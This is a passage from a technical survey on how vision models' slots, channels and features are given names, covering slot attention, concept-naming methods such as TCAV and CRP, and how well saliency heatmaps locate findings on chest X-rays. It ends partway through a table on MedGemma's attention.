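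In one task, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the model learns by combining these to reconstruct the original image. The masks were scored with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings of pixels and is 0% on average for random groupings and 100% for identical ones. On computer-generated scenes with up to six simple objects, the index was 98.8%. It was still 98.5% in greyscale, so the model did not depend on colour. But on a dataset of small block shapes, one of five training runs cut the images into stripes, and the reported average of 99.5% leaves out that run.

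The background also causes a problem because each patch's shares must add up to one, so even empty patches have to go to some slot. The models typically spread the background over all the slots. In a test with extra slots, only one of five models gave the background its own slot. The index ignored background pixels, so a slot could cover a lot of empty space without lowering the score.

A slot also has no name. The square may end up in slot 3 for one random start and in slot 1 for another, so a slot's number doesn't indicate its content. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (Zhao, Kannala and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes slots as sub-symbolic. Locatello and colleagues, in their second task, trained a classifier to predict shape, colour, material and size from each slot. An algorithm found the best one-to-one pairing between the predictions and the annotated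 objects, and the classifier learned from those pairs, with the annotations providing the words for each property.

### Slots on natural images

Photographs contain textures, shadows and objects that touch, and reconstructing their pixels gives little guidance about where one object ends. DINOSAUR, a widely used slot model, therefore reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision transformer instead. Results on photographs are still much weaker than on simple scenes. A common measure, mean best overlap, matches each annotated object to the predicted mask with the highest intersection over union (IoU) and averages those IoUs. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, DINOSAUR scored 53.3% on ClevrTex, which contains synthetic scenes with textured objects, and 28.3% on COCO, which contains everyday photographs. Their own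 method, DIAS, scored 64.2% and 32.8%.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. On the adjusted Rand index for foreground pixels only, DINOSAUR beat DIAS on ClevrTex by 89.4% to 80.5%. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) leaves this index out of its main results because the index favours masks that cover too much. The paper cites its own method's gain on one dataset, from 32.24 to 64.11, as an example of how the index can mislead.

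A fixed number of slots is one cause of poor masks. Chatzisavvas and colleagues started with 8 slots for COCO and 25 for a crowded synthetic dataset. When an image has fewer objects than slots, the spare slots compete for pieces of the same object. If two slots divide an object of 100 patches into 60 and 40, its best overlap is 0.6. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph in which a model with a fixed number of slots split a train into unrelated parts. With too few slots, several objects have to share one. If one slot covers two objects of 50 patches each, its overlap with each object is 0.5.

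Several methods remove or combine surplus slots. Zhao and colleagues group similar slots, remove the redundant ones and repeat the competition among the rest, so that the remaining slots can take over the patches of those removed. Liu and colleagues compare each slot with a learned collection of 512 typical slots and treat two slots with the same nearest match as duplicates. This could also remove a real object, because two identical red squares might have the same nearest match unless the typical slots also reflect position.

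Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots whose shares overlap. For two slots with shares pₙ and qₙ of patch n, the overlap is:

Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)

A merged slot is the average of the two original slots, weighted by how much of the image each covered. On PASCAL VOC photographs, merging slots only after training raised mean best overlap from 44.0% to 46.0%, and merging them during training as well raised it to 47.8%.

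Merging by this formula works better when two slots share the same patches than when they divide an object between them. Two slots that share every patch equally have an overlap of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, the highest value possible before any merging, because a patch's shares can't total more than one. If one slot holds 0.88 of the train's front half and the other holds 0.88 of its back half, the overlap is about 0.12. A clean split therefore looks much like two separate objects, and a threshold low enough to catch it might also merge objects that are separate.

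AdaSlot predicts how many slots an image needs. According to Liu and colleagues, it does not improve on standard slot attention for real images. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on COCO, its mean best overlap of 29.4% was slightly higher than DINOSAUR's, but its foreground index was lower.

Some apparent errors depend on what the annotators counted as an object. If they outlined a whole bicycle, a separate slot for each wheel lowers the score, even though those slots would be useful to someone asking about a wheel. Annotations can also group all objects of one class into a single region. The merged slots of Chatzisavvas and colleagues had a mean best overlap of 55.3% with such regions, compared with 47.8% for individual objects. One likely reason is that a slot sometimes covers several neighbouring objects of the same kind.

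### Reasoning over object vectors

Imperfect and unnamed objects can still be useful to a model. Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested this with the model Aloe in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*. MONet, an earlier unsupervised method, divides each video frame into object masks and turns each object into a vector. A transformer then receives the object vectors from all frames, along with the words of a question.

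The main test, CLEVRER, uses synthetic videos of colliding objects. Its hardest questions are counterfactual, such as which collision would not happen if the cylinder were absent. Aloe answered 75.6% of these correctly, compared with 46.5% for the best earlier model. Ding and colleagues then replaced the object vectors with grid features from a convolutional network, which they had first trained on a related task to make the comparison fairer. Accuracy dropped to 32.4% on the counterfactual questions, and from 94.0% to 74.9% on questions about what had happened in the video.

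Letting each object attend to objects in other frames also mattered. A version that processed the objects within each frame and then compared whole frames scored 55.1% on the counterfactual questions. This is good evidence that object vectors help on such tasks, at least in scenes where the objects are easy to separate.

The evidence about names is weaker. For each word, Ding and colleagues found the object that attended to it most in one head of the last layer. Objects generally attended to the words that described them, although the training data contained no object labels. Neither these attention weights nor the comparison with grid features shows that the answer depended on the match between object and word. The comparison changed how the model represented the image and did not isolate the effect of which words the objects attended to.

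### Slots that stand for classes

*SCOUTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assigns one slot to each class, so every slot has a name from the start. Its classifier replaces the softmax over slots with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. A slot with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0 for four patches gets weights of 0.88, 0.88, 0.5 and 0.5, regardless of the other slots' scores. Several classes can therefore give the same patch a high weight.

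Each class score is a sum over positions:

score of class c = e × Σᵢ Aᵢ꜀ × (sum of the features at position i)

A slot learns to find evidence for its class when e = +1 and evidence against it when e = −1. In one example, the sharp angle at the top right of a handwritten digit supports "7", and the horizontal line counts against "1". An extra term in training penalises the total attention. The designer chooses the weight of this term, and a higher weight makes the highlighted regions smaller.

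Li and colleagues display the attention weights A as the explanation. The model uses these weights to compute the class score, which is an advantage over maps that a separate method computes afterwards. But the score also depends on the features, so a position can look bright on the map but contribute very little to the score, as attention sinks do.

Each slot is named after a class rather than the region it highlights. The slot for "7" may highlight an angle, but the viewer supplies the word "angle". *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) describes a later version in which each slot is meant to attend to one visual concept, such as a pattern or a part of an object.

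### Names from logical rules

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules. The rules contain predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of an object, such as "is a digit" or "is a 7". *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) connects slots to predicates without labels for individual objects. Its system, DeepObjectLog, predicts the probability that each slot contains an object and the probability of each class for that slot. A logic program then adds up the probabilities of every combination of objects and classes that would produce the image's overall label.

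Suppose two slots each hold a digit that is either 0 or 1, and the image's label is the sum of the digits. The model gives slot 1 a probability of 0.8 of being a 1, and slot 2 a probability of 0.3. The probability that the sum is 1 is then:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

If the correct label is 1, training adjusts the network to raise this value. It can do so by making the network more confident that the first digit is 1 and the second is 0, or that the first is 0 and the second is 1, since both pairs fit the label.

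This ambiguity can lead to reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gets the right answer through wrong predicates. If a model is trained only on whether the two shapes in a picture have different colours, it could always call red "blue" and blue "red" and still get every answer right. Colamonaco and colleagues found a similar limit with playing cards. From a poker hand such as a pair, a model can learn that two cards have the same rank, but not which rank it is.

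DeepObjectLog and a baseline with the same rules but no slots were tested on images with up to three handwritten digits, with only the sum as a label. The baseline got 90.7% of the sums right but identified the complete set of digits in only 55.4% of the images, so in at least 35% of the images it reached the right sum despite getting a digit wrong. DeepObjectLog got 94.3% of the sums and 85.2% of the sets right. On new combinations of digits, its scores were 90.0% and 65.5%, so in at least 24% of those images it still reached the right sum with an error in the set of digits.

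DeepObjectLog also has to reconstruct the image, which provides information that the sum label can't. For example, a 0 in the image doesn't change the sum, so the label alone can't teach the model to detect it, but leaving it out makes the reconstruction worse.

### Masks from a phrase

Segmentation models that take text input learn masks and names together. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in an image or video. One part of the network combines image features with the phrase. A set of learned vectors, called object queries, then attends to the result, and each query predicts a box, a mask and the probability that its object matches the phrase.

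A separate presence token estimates whether the image contains anything that fits the phrase. The final score of a query is the product of the two:

P(match) = P(phrase fits something in the image) × P(this query matches, given that something does)

Suppose someone asks a model to find a "blue square" in a picture of a red square and a blue circle. A query on the red square might get a match score of 0.8 because it is the only square. If the presence token gives a 0.1 probability that the picture contains a blue square, the final score is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Carion and colleagues separated the two estimates because recognising a concept can require the whole image, while outlining an object is a local task.

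The training data contained 4 million different phrases with checked masks and a larger set labelled by other models. It included hard negatives, which are plausible phrases for things that are not in the image. In shorter training runs, using 30 hard negatives per image instead of none raised the correlation between predicted and actual presence from 0.44 to 0.68. The quality of the masks for objects that were present hardly changed, from 62.4 to 62.8. A model can thus be good at outlining named things but poor at detecting that a name does not apply. The gain does not establish that the model binds colour to shape, since a phrase can be wrong in many other ways.

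The main score for SAM 3 multiplies mask quality by a correlation that measures how accurately the named object's presence or absence is identified. On a benchmark of varied phrases, SAM 3 scored 54.1, people 72.8 and the strongest earlier model 24.6. SAM 3 trailed people on both factors, with 65.9 against 77.0 for mask quality and 0.82 against 0.94 for presence.

People sometimes disagree about which mask is right for a phrase. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, "large" depends on the viewer, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. Carion and colleagues therefore collected three annotations for each phrase and scored the model's output against the closest one. They also limited the model to simple noun phrases and combined it with a language model for requests that need reasoning.

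A researcher can prompt SAM 3 with the word "wheel" to get a mask of the wheel in a photograph, then lay that mask over another model's heatmap. The label "wheel" comes from the researcher's prompt and SAM 3's training, and the other model may have no representation of a wheel.

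## How activation patterns are given names

Laying a named mask over a heatmap is the simplest way to attach a word to a model's activity, because it requires no assumptions about what the model's internal units represent. In other methods, researchers assume that a channel, a direction in activation space or a learned feature represents a concept, then look for a word that fits it. The word may come from an annotator, an analyst's choice of example pictures or another model, and its reliability depends partly on that source.

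### Shares of attention for named objects

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, used masks to monitor simulated robots. The robots ran on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Each time the model chooses an action, the monitor computes a heatmap from gradient-weighted attention, scales it so that it adds up to one, and divides it among the objects in the scene:

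share of object o = Σₚ aₚ cₚₒ

The attention on patch p is aₚ, and cₚₒ is the fraction of that patch covered by the object's mask. Take a version of the two-shape picture with only four patches, whose attention values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The red square covers all of the first patch and half of the second. The blue circle covers a quarter of the third and all of the fourth. The shares are then:

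square: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

circle: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15

The remaining 0.30 belongs to the background. The formula splits each patch's attention in proportion to area, so the square gets half of the second patch's attention even if the network used only the background there. If attention were spread evenly over the image, each object's share would equal the fraction of the image it covers, so a large object can have a large share just because of its size.

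The names come from the instruction and the masks. For "put the bowl on the plate", the monitor adds the shares of the bowl and the plate. It tracks this total alongside the share of the strongest competing object, of all other objects and of the robot's gripper. It then compares the four numbers over time with those from a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if they differ too much for three seconds.

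Across four models, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failing runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones. In tests of one model on unfamiliar instructions, the median early share of the relevant named object was higher when the robot went on to engage with it (0.26) than when it did not (0.06).

The robot's movements were also a useful signal. When Darwish and colleagues applied the same stopping rule to movements alone, it caught 72% to 100% of failures, compared with 40% to 82% using only the named objects' share of attention. In most of the failures that the full monitor didn't catch, attention was normal, and the robot attended to the right object but then physically missed it.

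The labels can't be more specific than the masks. The simulator provided exact masks, but Darwish and colleagues also tried masks from a segmentation program. At the resolution they used, the program could not tell three drawers and the body of a cabinet apart and merged them into one object, so the monitor could no longer assign attention to a particular drawer.

### Matching a channel to annotated regions

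A large share of attention on the bowl does not imply that any part of the model represents bowls. Network Dissection, a method published in 2017, looks for channels in a convolutional network that represent concepts. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) describes the method as comparing the region where a channel is highly active with an annotated mask of a concept. If the IoU of the two regions exceeds a threshold, the channel gets the concept's name.

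For example, a channel might be highly active at 40 pixels of an image in which the annotated wheel covers 60 pixels, and the two regions might share 20 pixels. Together they cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20 / 80 = 0.25. The channel would be named "wheel" at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.3.

Very different channels can have the same IoU. A channel active at only 15 pixels, all on the 60-pixel wheel, has an IoU of 15 / 60 = 0.25. It responds to a small part of the wheel, perhaps the hub. A channel active at 240 pixels that include the whole wheel also has an IoU of 60 / 240 = 0.25, but it responds to a lot of the wheel's surroundings as well.

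The main strength of this method is that it uses human annotations and penalises activity outside the concept as well as gaps inside it. A channel that was active everywhere would cover every wheel but would still score badly. The drawback is that the method needs annotated images. Broden, the image collection associated with Network Dissection, contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concept labels, and a channel that responds to something these labels don't cover can only get an approximate name or none.

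CLIP-Dissect needs no masks because it uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors that can be compared. It computes how well each image in a dataset matches a word such as "wheel", then finds the channel whose activity across the images follows those scores most closely. This works with any list of words, but it compares whole images, so if wheels and roads nearly always appear together, a channel that responds to roads could be named "wheel".

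### Directions defined by example pictures

A concept may also correspond to a combination of many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represented concepts as directions in the space of a layer's activations, which they called concept activation vectors (CAVs). Their method for testing whether a direction matters to a class is called TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", it works as follows:

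1. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV, v, is a vector of length one that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra picture x, the directional derivative measures how the zebra score h would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v: S(x) = ∇h · v.

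The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. For example, in a layer with two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8). A picture with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) gives S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, which counts in favour of stripes. A picture with a gradient of (0.1, −0.3) gives S = 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18, which counts against. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. Only the sign of S counts, so a class that barely responds to stripes can have the same score as one that depends on them heavily.

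A linear classifier will also find a direction for a meaningless set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This check removed a high score for "dotted" at one layer of a network classifying zebras.

The analyst chooses the name of a concept activation vector (CAV), and the example pictures determine what that name means. When Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the three best matches were pinstripes. The direction labelled "CEO" probably represented suits and ties. The method would not have shown whether the direction represented the job or the clothes associated with it.

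The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could check its scores against a separate estimate of what the networks relied on. They trained four networks to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that still did well must have relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. TCAV might not be as accurate for finer concepts, because a picture and a caption are much easier to separate than the stripes and outline of a zebra.

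### A separate heatmap for each channel

TCAV produces one number for a whole class and does not locate the concept in an image. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, produces a heatmap for each channel. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a class score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

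relevance passed from unit j to input i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to that unit, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to it. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2.

LRP combines all the relevance that reaches each pixel into one heatmap. CRP stops at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero and continues. If a layer has two channels with relevances of 6 and 4, CRP can produce one heatmap that adds up to 6 and another that adds up to 4, while LRP would show only their sum. The separate heatmaps recover some of the information that a single one discards, including which channel was relevant where.

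To name each channel, Achtibat and colleagues found the images in which it had been most relevant to the prediction, cropped them to the relevant parts and looked for what they had in common. They chose images by relevance rather than activation because a channel can activate strongly without contributing much to the prediction. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, they named two channels "red spot" and "black eyes", whose heatmaps marked the head, and named two others "dots", whose heatmaps marked the body. They describe these names as their own subjective reading of the images, and another reader might have called "black eyes" something like "dark, shiny circles".

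CRP can be useful even when the names given to concepts are imperfect. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around some images, and asked people to judge from various explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6%. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. The participants knew what to look for, so the study is stronger evidence that CRP helps people check a suspicion than that it helps them form one.

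### Building the names into the model

The methods so far name parts of an already trained network. For a concept bottleneck model (CBM), researchers choose the named concepts before training. One layer has a unit for each concept, and the model predicts the class from those units' scores. According to *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025), the original CBM learned its concept scores from manual annotations, while later versions used CLIP to score the training images.

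When the last layer is linear, each concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by a weight. If "zebra" has a weight of 2 for "striped" and −1 for "spotted", an image that scores 0.9 for "striped" and 0.2 for "spotted" gets a zebra score of 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The strongest argument for this design is that the reasons for a prediction are part of its calculation. But this applies only to the step from concepts to class, not the step from image to concepts. If the unit named "striped" also responds to grassland, the model can use grassland to recognise zebras, and the explanation will still refer to stripes.

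Earlier CBMs gave each concept one score for the whole image. Benou and Riklin Raviv's model, SALF-CBM, adds a map for each concept. GPT first produces a list of concepts by answering questions such as which features are most important for recognising each class. Benou and Riklin Raviv then remove unsuitable entries, which leaves 4,741 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Next, they draw a small red circle on a training image at each position of a 7 by 7 grid, one circle at a time, because a red circle tends to direct CLIP's output towards the marked area. CLIP then measures how well each of the 49 marked images matches each concept.

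A new layer learns to reproduce these 49 scores from the network's features, which gives a 7 by 7 map for each concept. The model reduces each map to one number, and a final layer predicts the class from a small selection of these numbers. GPT supplies the words, and CLIP links them to the image. Checking whether each map highlights the part it is named after requires a separate test.

SALF-CBM classified 75.32% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.95% for an earlier CBM that also used CLIP and 74.35% for the original network with a similarly sparse last layer. On a dataset of bird species, it scored 74.35%, slightly below the original network's 75.96%. Evidently, a model can use named concepts without losing much accuracy. But accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right, because a model could classify images accurately from thousands of graded scores even if many of those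 scores had the wrong names.

Editing the maps offers better evidence. In one example, SALF-CBM misclassified a picture of a traffic light as a parking meter, and its maps showed concepts related to signs where the lights were. Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that area, and the prediction changed to "traffic light", as the labels imply it should. However, a still photograph cannot show an ability to change color, so the map with that name must respond to something else, most likely the appearance of objects that GPT and CLIP associate with the phrase.

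### Features that get their names afterwards

A list of concepts prepared in advance can omit things that a network has learned. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of features from the activations and leaves the naming until later. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, applied SAEs to the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. An SAE turns an activation vector z into a longer list of feature values and then reconstructs the vector from them:

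f = TopK(z W₁ + b₁)

reconstruction = f W₂ + b₂

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to z. Each row of W₂ is the direction of one feature.

Superposition motivates the method. It is the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Suppose a network has two units, and "red" has the direction (1, 0), "square" (−0.5, 0.87) and "blue" (−0.5, −0.87). A patch of a red square would have activations of about (0.5, 0.87), and a patch of a blue square (−1, 0). The first unit contributes to all three directions, so no single word describes it. An SAE that had learned the three directions could express the first patch's activations as "red" plus "square" and the second's as "square" plus "blue".

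Ferrando and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features, too many to name easily by hand. The usual automatic approach is to collect the images that activate a feature most and have a vision-language model describe what they have in common. Ferrando and colleagues used five images per feature. In one version they hid the patches where the feature was inactive, and in another they laid a heatmap over the full image. This approach relies on correlation, so a feature that responds to branches may be labelled "bird" if most of the images show birds on branches.

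They instead gave the encoder a plain white image, added the feature's direction to the activations at every position in one layer, and asked the language model to describe the image. Adding a direction in this way is called steering. The white image contains no branches, so a description of branches must come from the added direction or from the language model's general tendencies. Random directions of the same length produced much worse descriptions, which makes the language model's general tendencies a less likely explanation.

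Ferrando and colleagues compared the descriptions by using an image generator to turn each one into pictures. They calculated the probability that such a picture would activate the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph. This probability would be about 0.5 for a useless description.

| How the description was produced | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
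| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top images with heatmaps, plus steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst on this test, although its descriptions improved with larger language models. Combining steering with the top images gave the best results for both encoders. These results best support using steering alongside example images rather than in place of them.

Steering also exposed some errors caused by context. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the descriptions from steering and from top images differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For 125 of these features in InternVL3, the description based on top images with heatmaps was of an animal, while the steering description was of a background. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this number to 19, even without steering. The comparison uses the steering descriptions as the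 reference and covers only the features with the largest differences, so it doesn't show how common such errors are among all features.

### Many channels for one concept, many concepts for one channel

Channels and concepts often don't match one to one, although a method that gives each channel one name assumes they do. In one network, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that responded to the white lettering of watermarks in photographs of safes, whistles and mops. The same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. "Lettering" describes much of what the channel does, but removing it to stop the network using watermarks might also make the network worse at recognising pumas.

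Several channels can also fit the same name. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that were active on buttons. Two represented round buttons and counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop". Another represented the layout of a keyboard and had the opposite effects. All of them could reasonably be named "button", but that name would hide a difference the network uses to tell the two classes apart.

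Because of this many-to-many relation, a combination of channels can match a concept better than any one of them. If channel A has an activation of 1 on wheels and clock faces, and channel B has an activation of 1 on wheels and roads, "wheel" is not an accurate name for either. Their sum is 2 on wheels and 1 on clock faces and roads, so a threshold between 1 and 2 picks out the wheels. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that even a high similarity score between a concept and a channel did not guarantee a good match, and that the best channel varied from image to image.

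Their method, CE-FAM, therefore combines channels separately for each concept and image. A small additional network receives the average activation of every channel at several layers of a classifier, and learns to produce the vector that CLIP would give the same image. CE-FAM relies on CLIP to link images to phrases, so it scores a concept by comparing the network's output with CLIP's vector for a phrase the user supplies, such as "blue feather". It then computes a Grad-CAM map at each layer, using the concept score instead of the class score, and chooses the layer where masking the most important channels lowers the concept score most.

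Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the maps with annotated regions on a scale where 0 corresponds to a random region and 1 to a perfect one. For ResNet50, a standard classifier, CE-FAM averaged 0.361 and CLIP-Dissect 0.334. CE-FAM was clearly better for objects (0.459 against 0.327) but worse for colours (0.294 against 0.393), possibly because some channels already respond to a single colour and mixing in others would only blur the map. These scores use the best of each method's top four maps. Using only the first map, the averages fell to 0.239 for CE-FAM and 0.220 for CLIP-Dissect. Combining channels therefore helps somewhat, but most maps are still far from accurate.

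CE-FAM also measures how much a concept contributes to a prediction, by masking the channels that matter most to the concept and recording the change in the class score. In one case, ResNet50 had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow regions of the image, the classifier correctly predicted "indigo bunting". This is the best evidence for the method because it tests the classifier itself, whereas the concept score alone shows only that the additional network can recover something like CLIP's description from the classifier's activations.

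Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, returned to concept vectors but automated the choice of examples. GPT-4o lists visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model that accepts text looks for them in the images. ConEx keeps an attribute only if the segmentation model finds it in at least 15% of the images of its class and if it passes a test of how much of the object the attributes cover. It then takes 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts, and subtracts one average from the other:

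concept vector = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

With two channels and averages of (4, 1) and (1, 2), the vector is (3, −1). A position with activations of (2, 1) gets a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. A position with activations of (0, 2) gets −2, which ConEx sets to zero. ConEx then scales the resulting map and multiplies it by a second map, computed with LRP, that shows how much the concept's channels contributed to the class. A region is therefore bright only if it matches the concept and was relevant to the prediction.

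Using segments matters because a full picture of a hornbill contains leaves and sky as well as a yellow beak, and all of them affect the average. To test this, Elisha and colleagues replaced their vectors with ones that an earlier method built from full images. They then revealed each image gradually, starting with the areas that the explanation ranked highest, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence rose. The score fell from 59.21 to 56.98, a small difference in the expected direction.

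They also checked how closely each vector matched new segments of its concept. For ResNet50, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the best of three earlier methods. The new segments came from the same segmentation model, so this test would not show whether the model had consistently marked the whole head when prompted for a beak.

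ConEx can also build concept vectors for vision transformers, but it produces maps only for convolutional networks. In a transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so a patch whose vector matches "yellow beak" may not be on the beak.

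## Do heatmaps fall on the thing that is named?

A person can check whether a map labelled "yellow beak" is bright on the beak by outlining the beak by hand and comparing the outline with the bright region. Many studies of this kind use chest X-rays, because radiologists name what they see and can mark where it is. Visible signs of disease, which radiologists call findings, range from cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart that fills much of the lower chest, to nodules less than three centimetres across.

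### Measures of overlap

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the marked region. A second measure, the mass inside, is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the region. Darwish and colleagues used such shares to monitor robots, and *SAIL* (2026) uses them to divide a heatmap among the layers of the retina in eye scans. The third common measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares two regions, so the map must first be turned into one, usually by keeping only the scores above a threshold. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses the related measures of coverage (the fraction of the marked region that the kept area covers) and precision (the fraction of the kept area that lies inside the marked region).

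One map can score very differently on these measures. Suppose an image has 100 patches and a nodule covers four of them. One of the four scores 0.06 and the other three score 0.03 each, while no patch elsewhere exceeds 0.02. The highest point is on the nodule, so the map counts as a hit in the pointing game, but the mass inside the nodule is only 0.15. If only the ten highest patches are kept, they include the whole nodule and six other patches, so coverage is 1, and precision and IoU are both 0.4.

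The threshold also limits a map's possible scores. *PSF-Med* keeps the top 10% of positions in the attention map of MedGemma, a VLM for medical images. If a nodule fills 1% of the image, precision can't exceed 0.1 even for a perfect map. If an enlarged heart fills 25%, coverage can't exceed 0.4.

Many datasets mark findings with boxes, so researchers must also choose how to draw a box from the heatmap. If a map has one bright spot in each lung, a box around both spots includes everything between them, while a box around the larger spot misses the other lung. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared thirteen ways of extracting a map from the same type of classifier. It found that fragmented maps were not necessarily poor at locating findings, but their scores depended more on the rule for drawing the box than those of other maps did.

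All these measures need a baseline. In the nodule example, a map spread evenly over the image would have 4% of its mass on the nodule, so 15% is a fairly good result. The same 15% on a heart that fills a quarter of the image would be worse than an even spread. Random boxes of the same size correct for size but not for position. Hearts are nearly always in the same place, so a map that never changed between patients could still score well on cardiomegaly. A stricter baseline is a template that marks the usual position of each finding without using the image.

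### Classifiers compared with radiologists

CheXlocalize, published in 2022, is the standard early benchmark. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the study, which tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* lists the methods, which include Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. A single unlucky training run can't explain this result, because the researchers applied each method to three types of convolutional network and trained an ensemble of 30 networks for every combination.

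The gap remains in a more recent test. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Radiologists had also marked each of 520 findings with a single point. The peak of the map fell inside the reference region for 57.5% of these findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16. The radiologists' points fell inside it for 88.8%, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

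The hit rates for all annotated findings varied considerably between datasets:

| Dataset | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| CheXpert | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

The datasets differ in their annotations and mix of findings as well as their patients. CheXpert has detailed outlines, while the other two have boxes. The mix of findings also matters a lot. On the NIH images, DenseNet-121's peak was inside the box for 96.4% of cardiomegaly cases, but a fixed template would also locate cardiomegaly.

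If a classifier relies on the disease itself, its heatmaps should be more accurate for the findings it flags. For DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, the hit rate rose from 54.1% for all annotated findings to 68.7% for flagged ones, but for ViT-B/16 it fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. The hit rates alone don't show whether the transformer used evidence outside the marked regions or Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, represented the transformer's evidence badly.

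A classifier can also flag a disease that isn't there, in which case no region of the image is the correct one to highlight. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that hospital teams who inspect heatmap overlays may mistake a plausible heatmap for a correct prediction, so their proposed audit includes false positives.

### Vision-language models

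VLMs generally do worse than classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) measured how much of MedGemma's attention fell inside the boxes around 637 findings, then repeated the measurement with boxes in other places:

| Box | Share of attention inside |
|---|---|
| Around the finding | 3.7% |
| Shifted from the finding | 4.2% |
| Random, with a random size | 4.8% |
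| Random, far from the finding | 5.2% |

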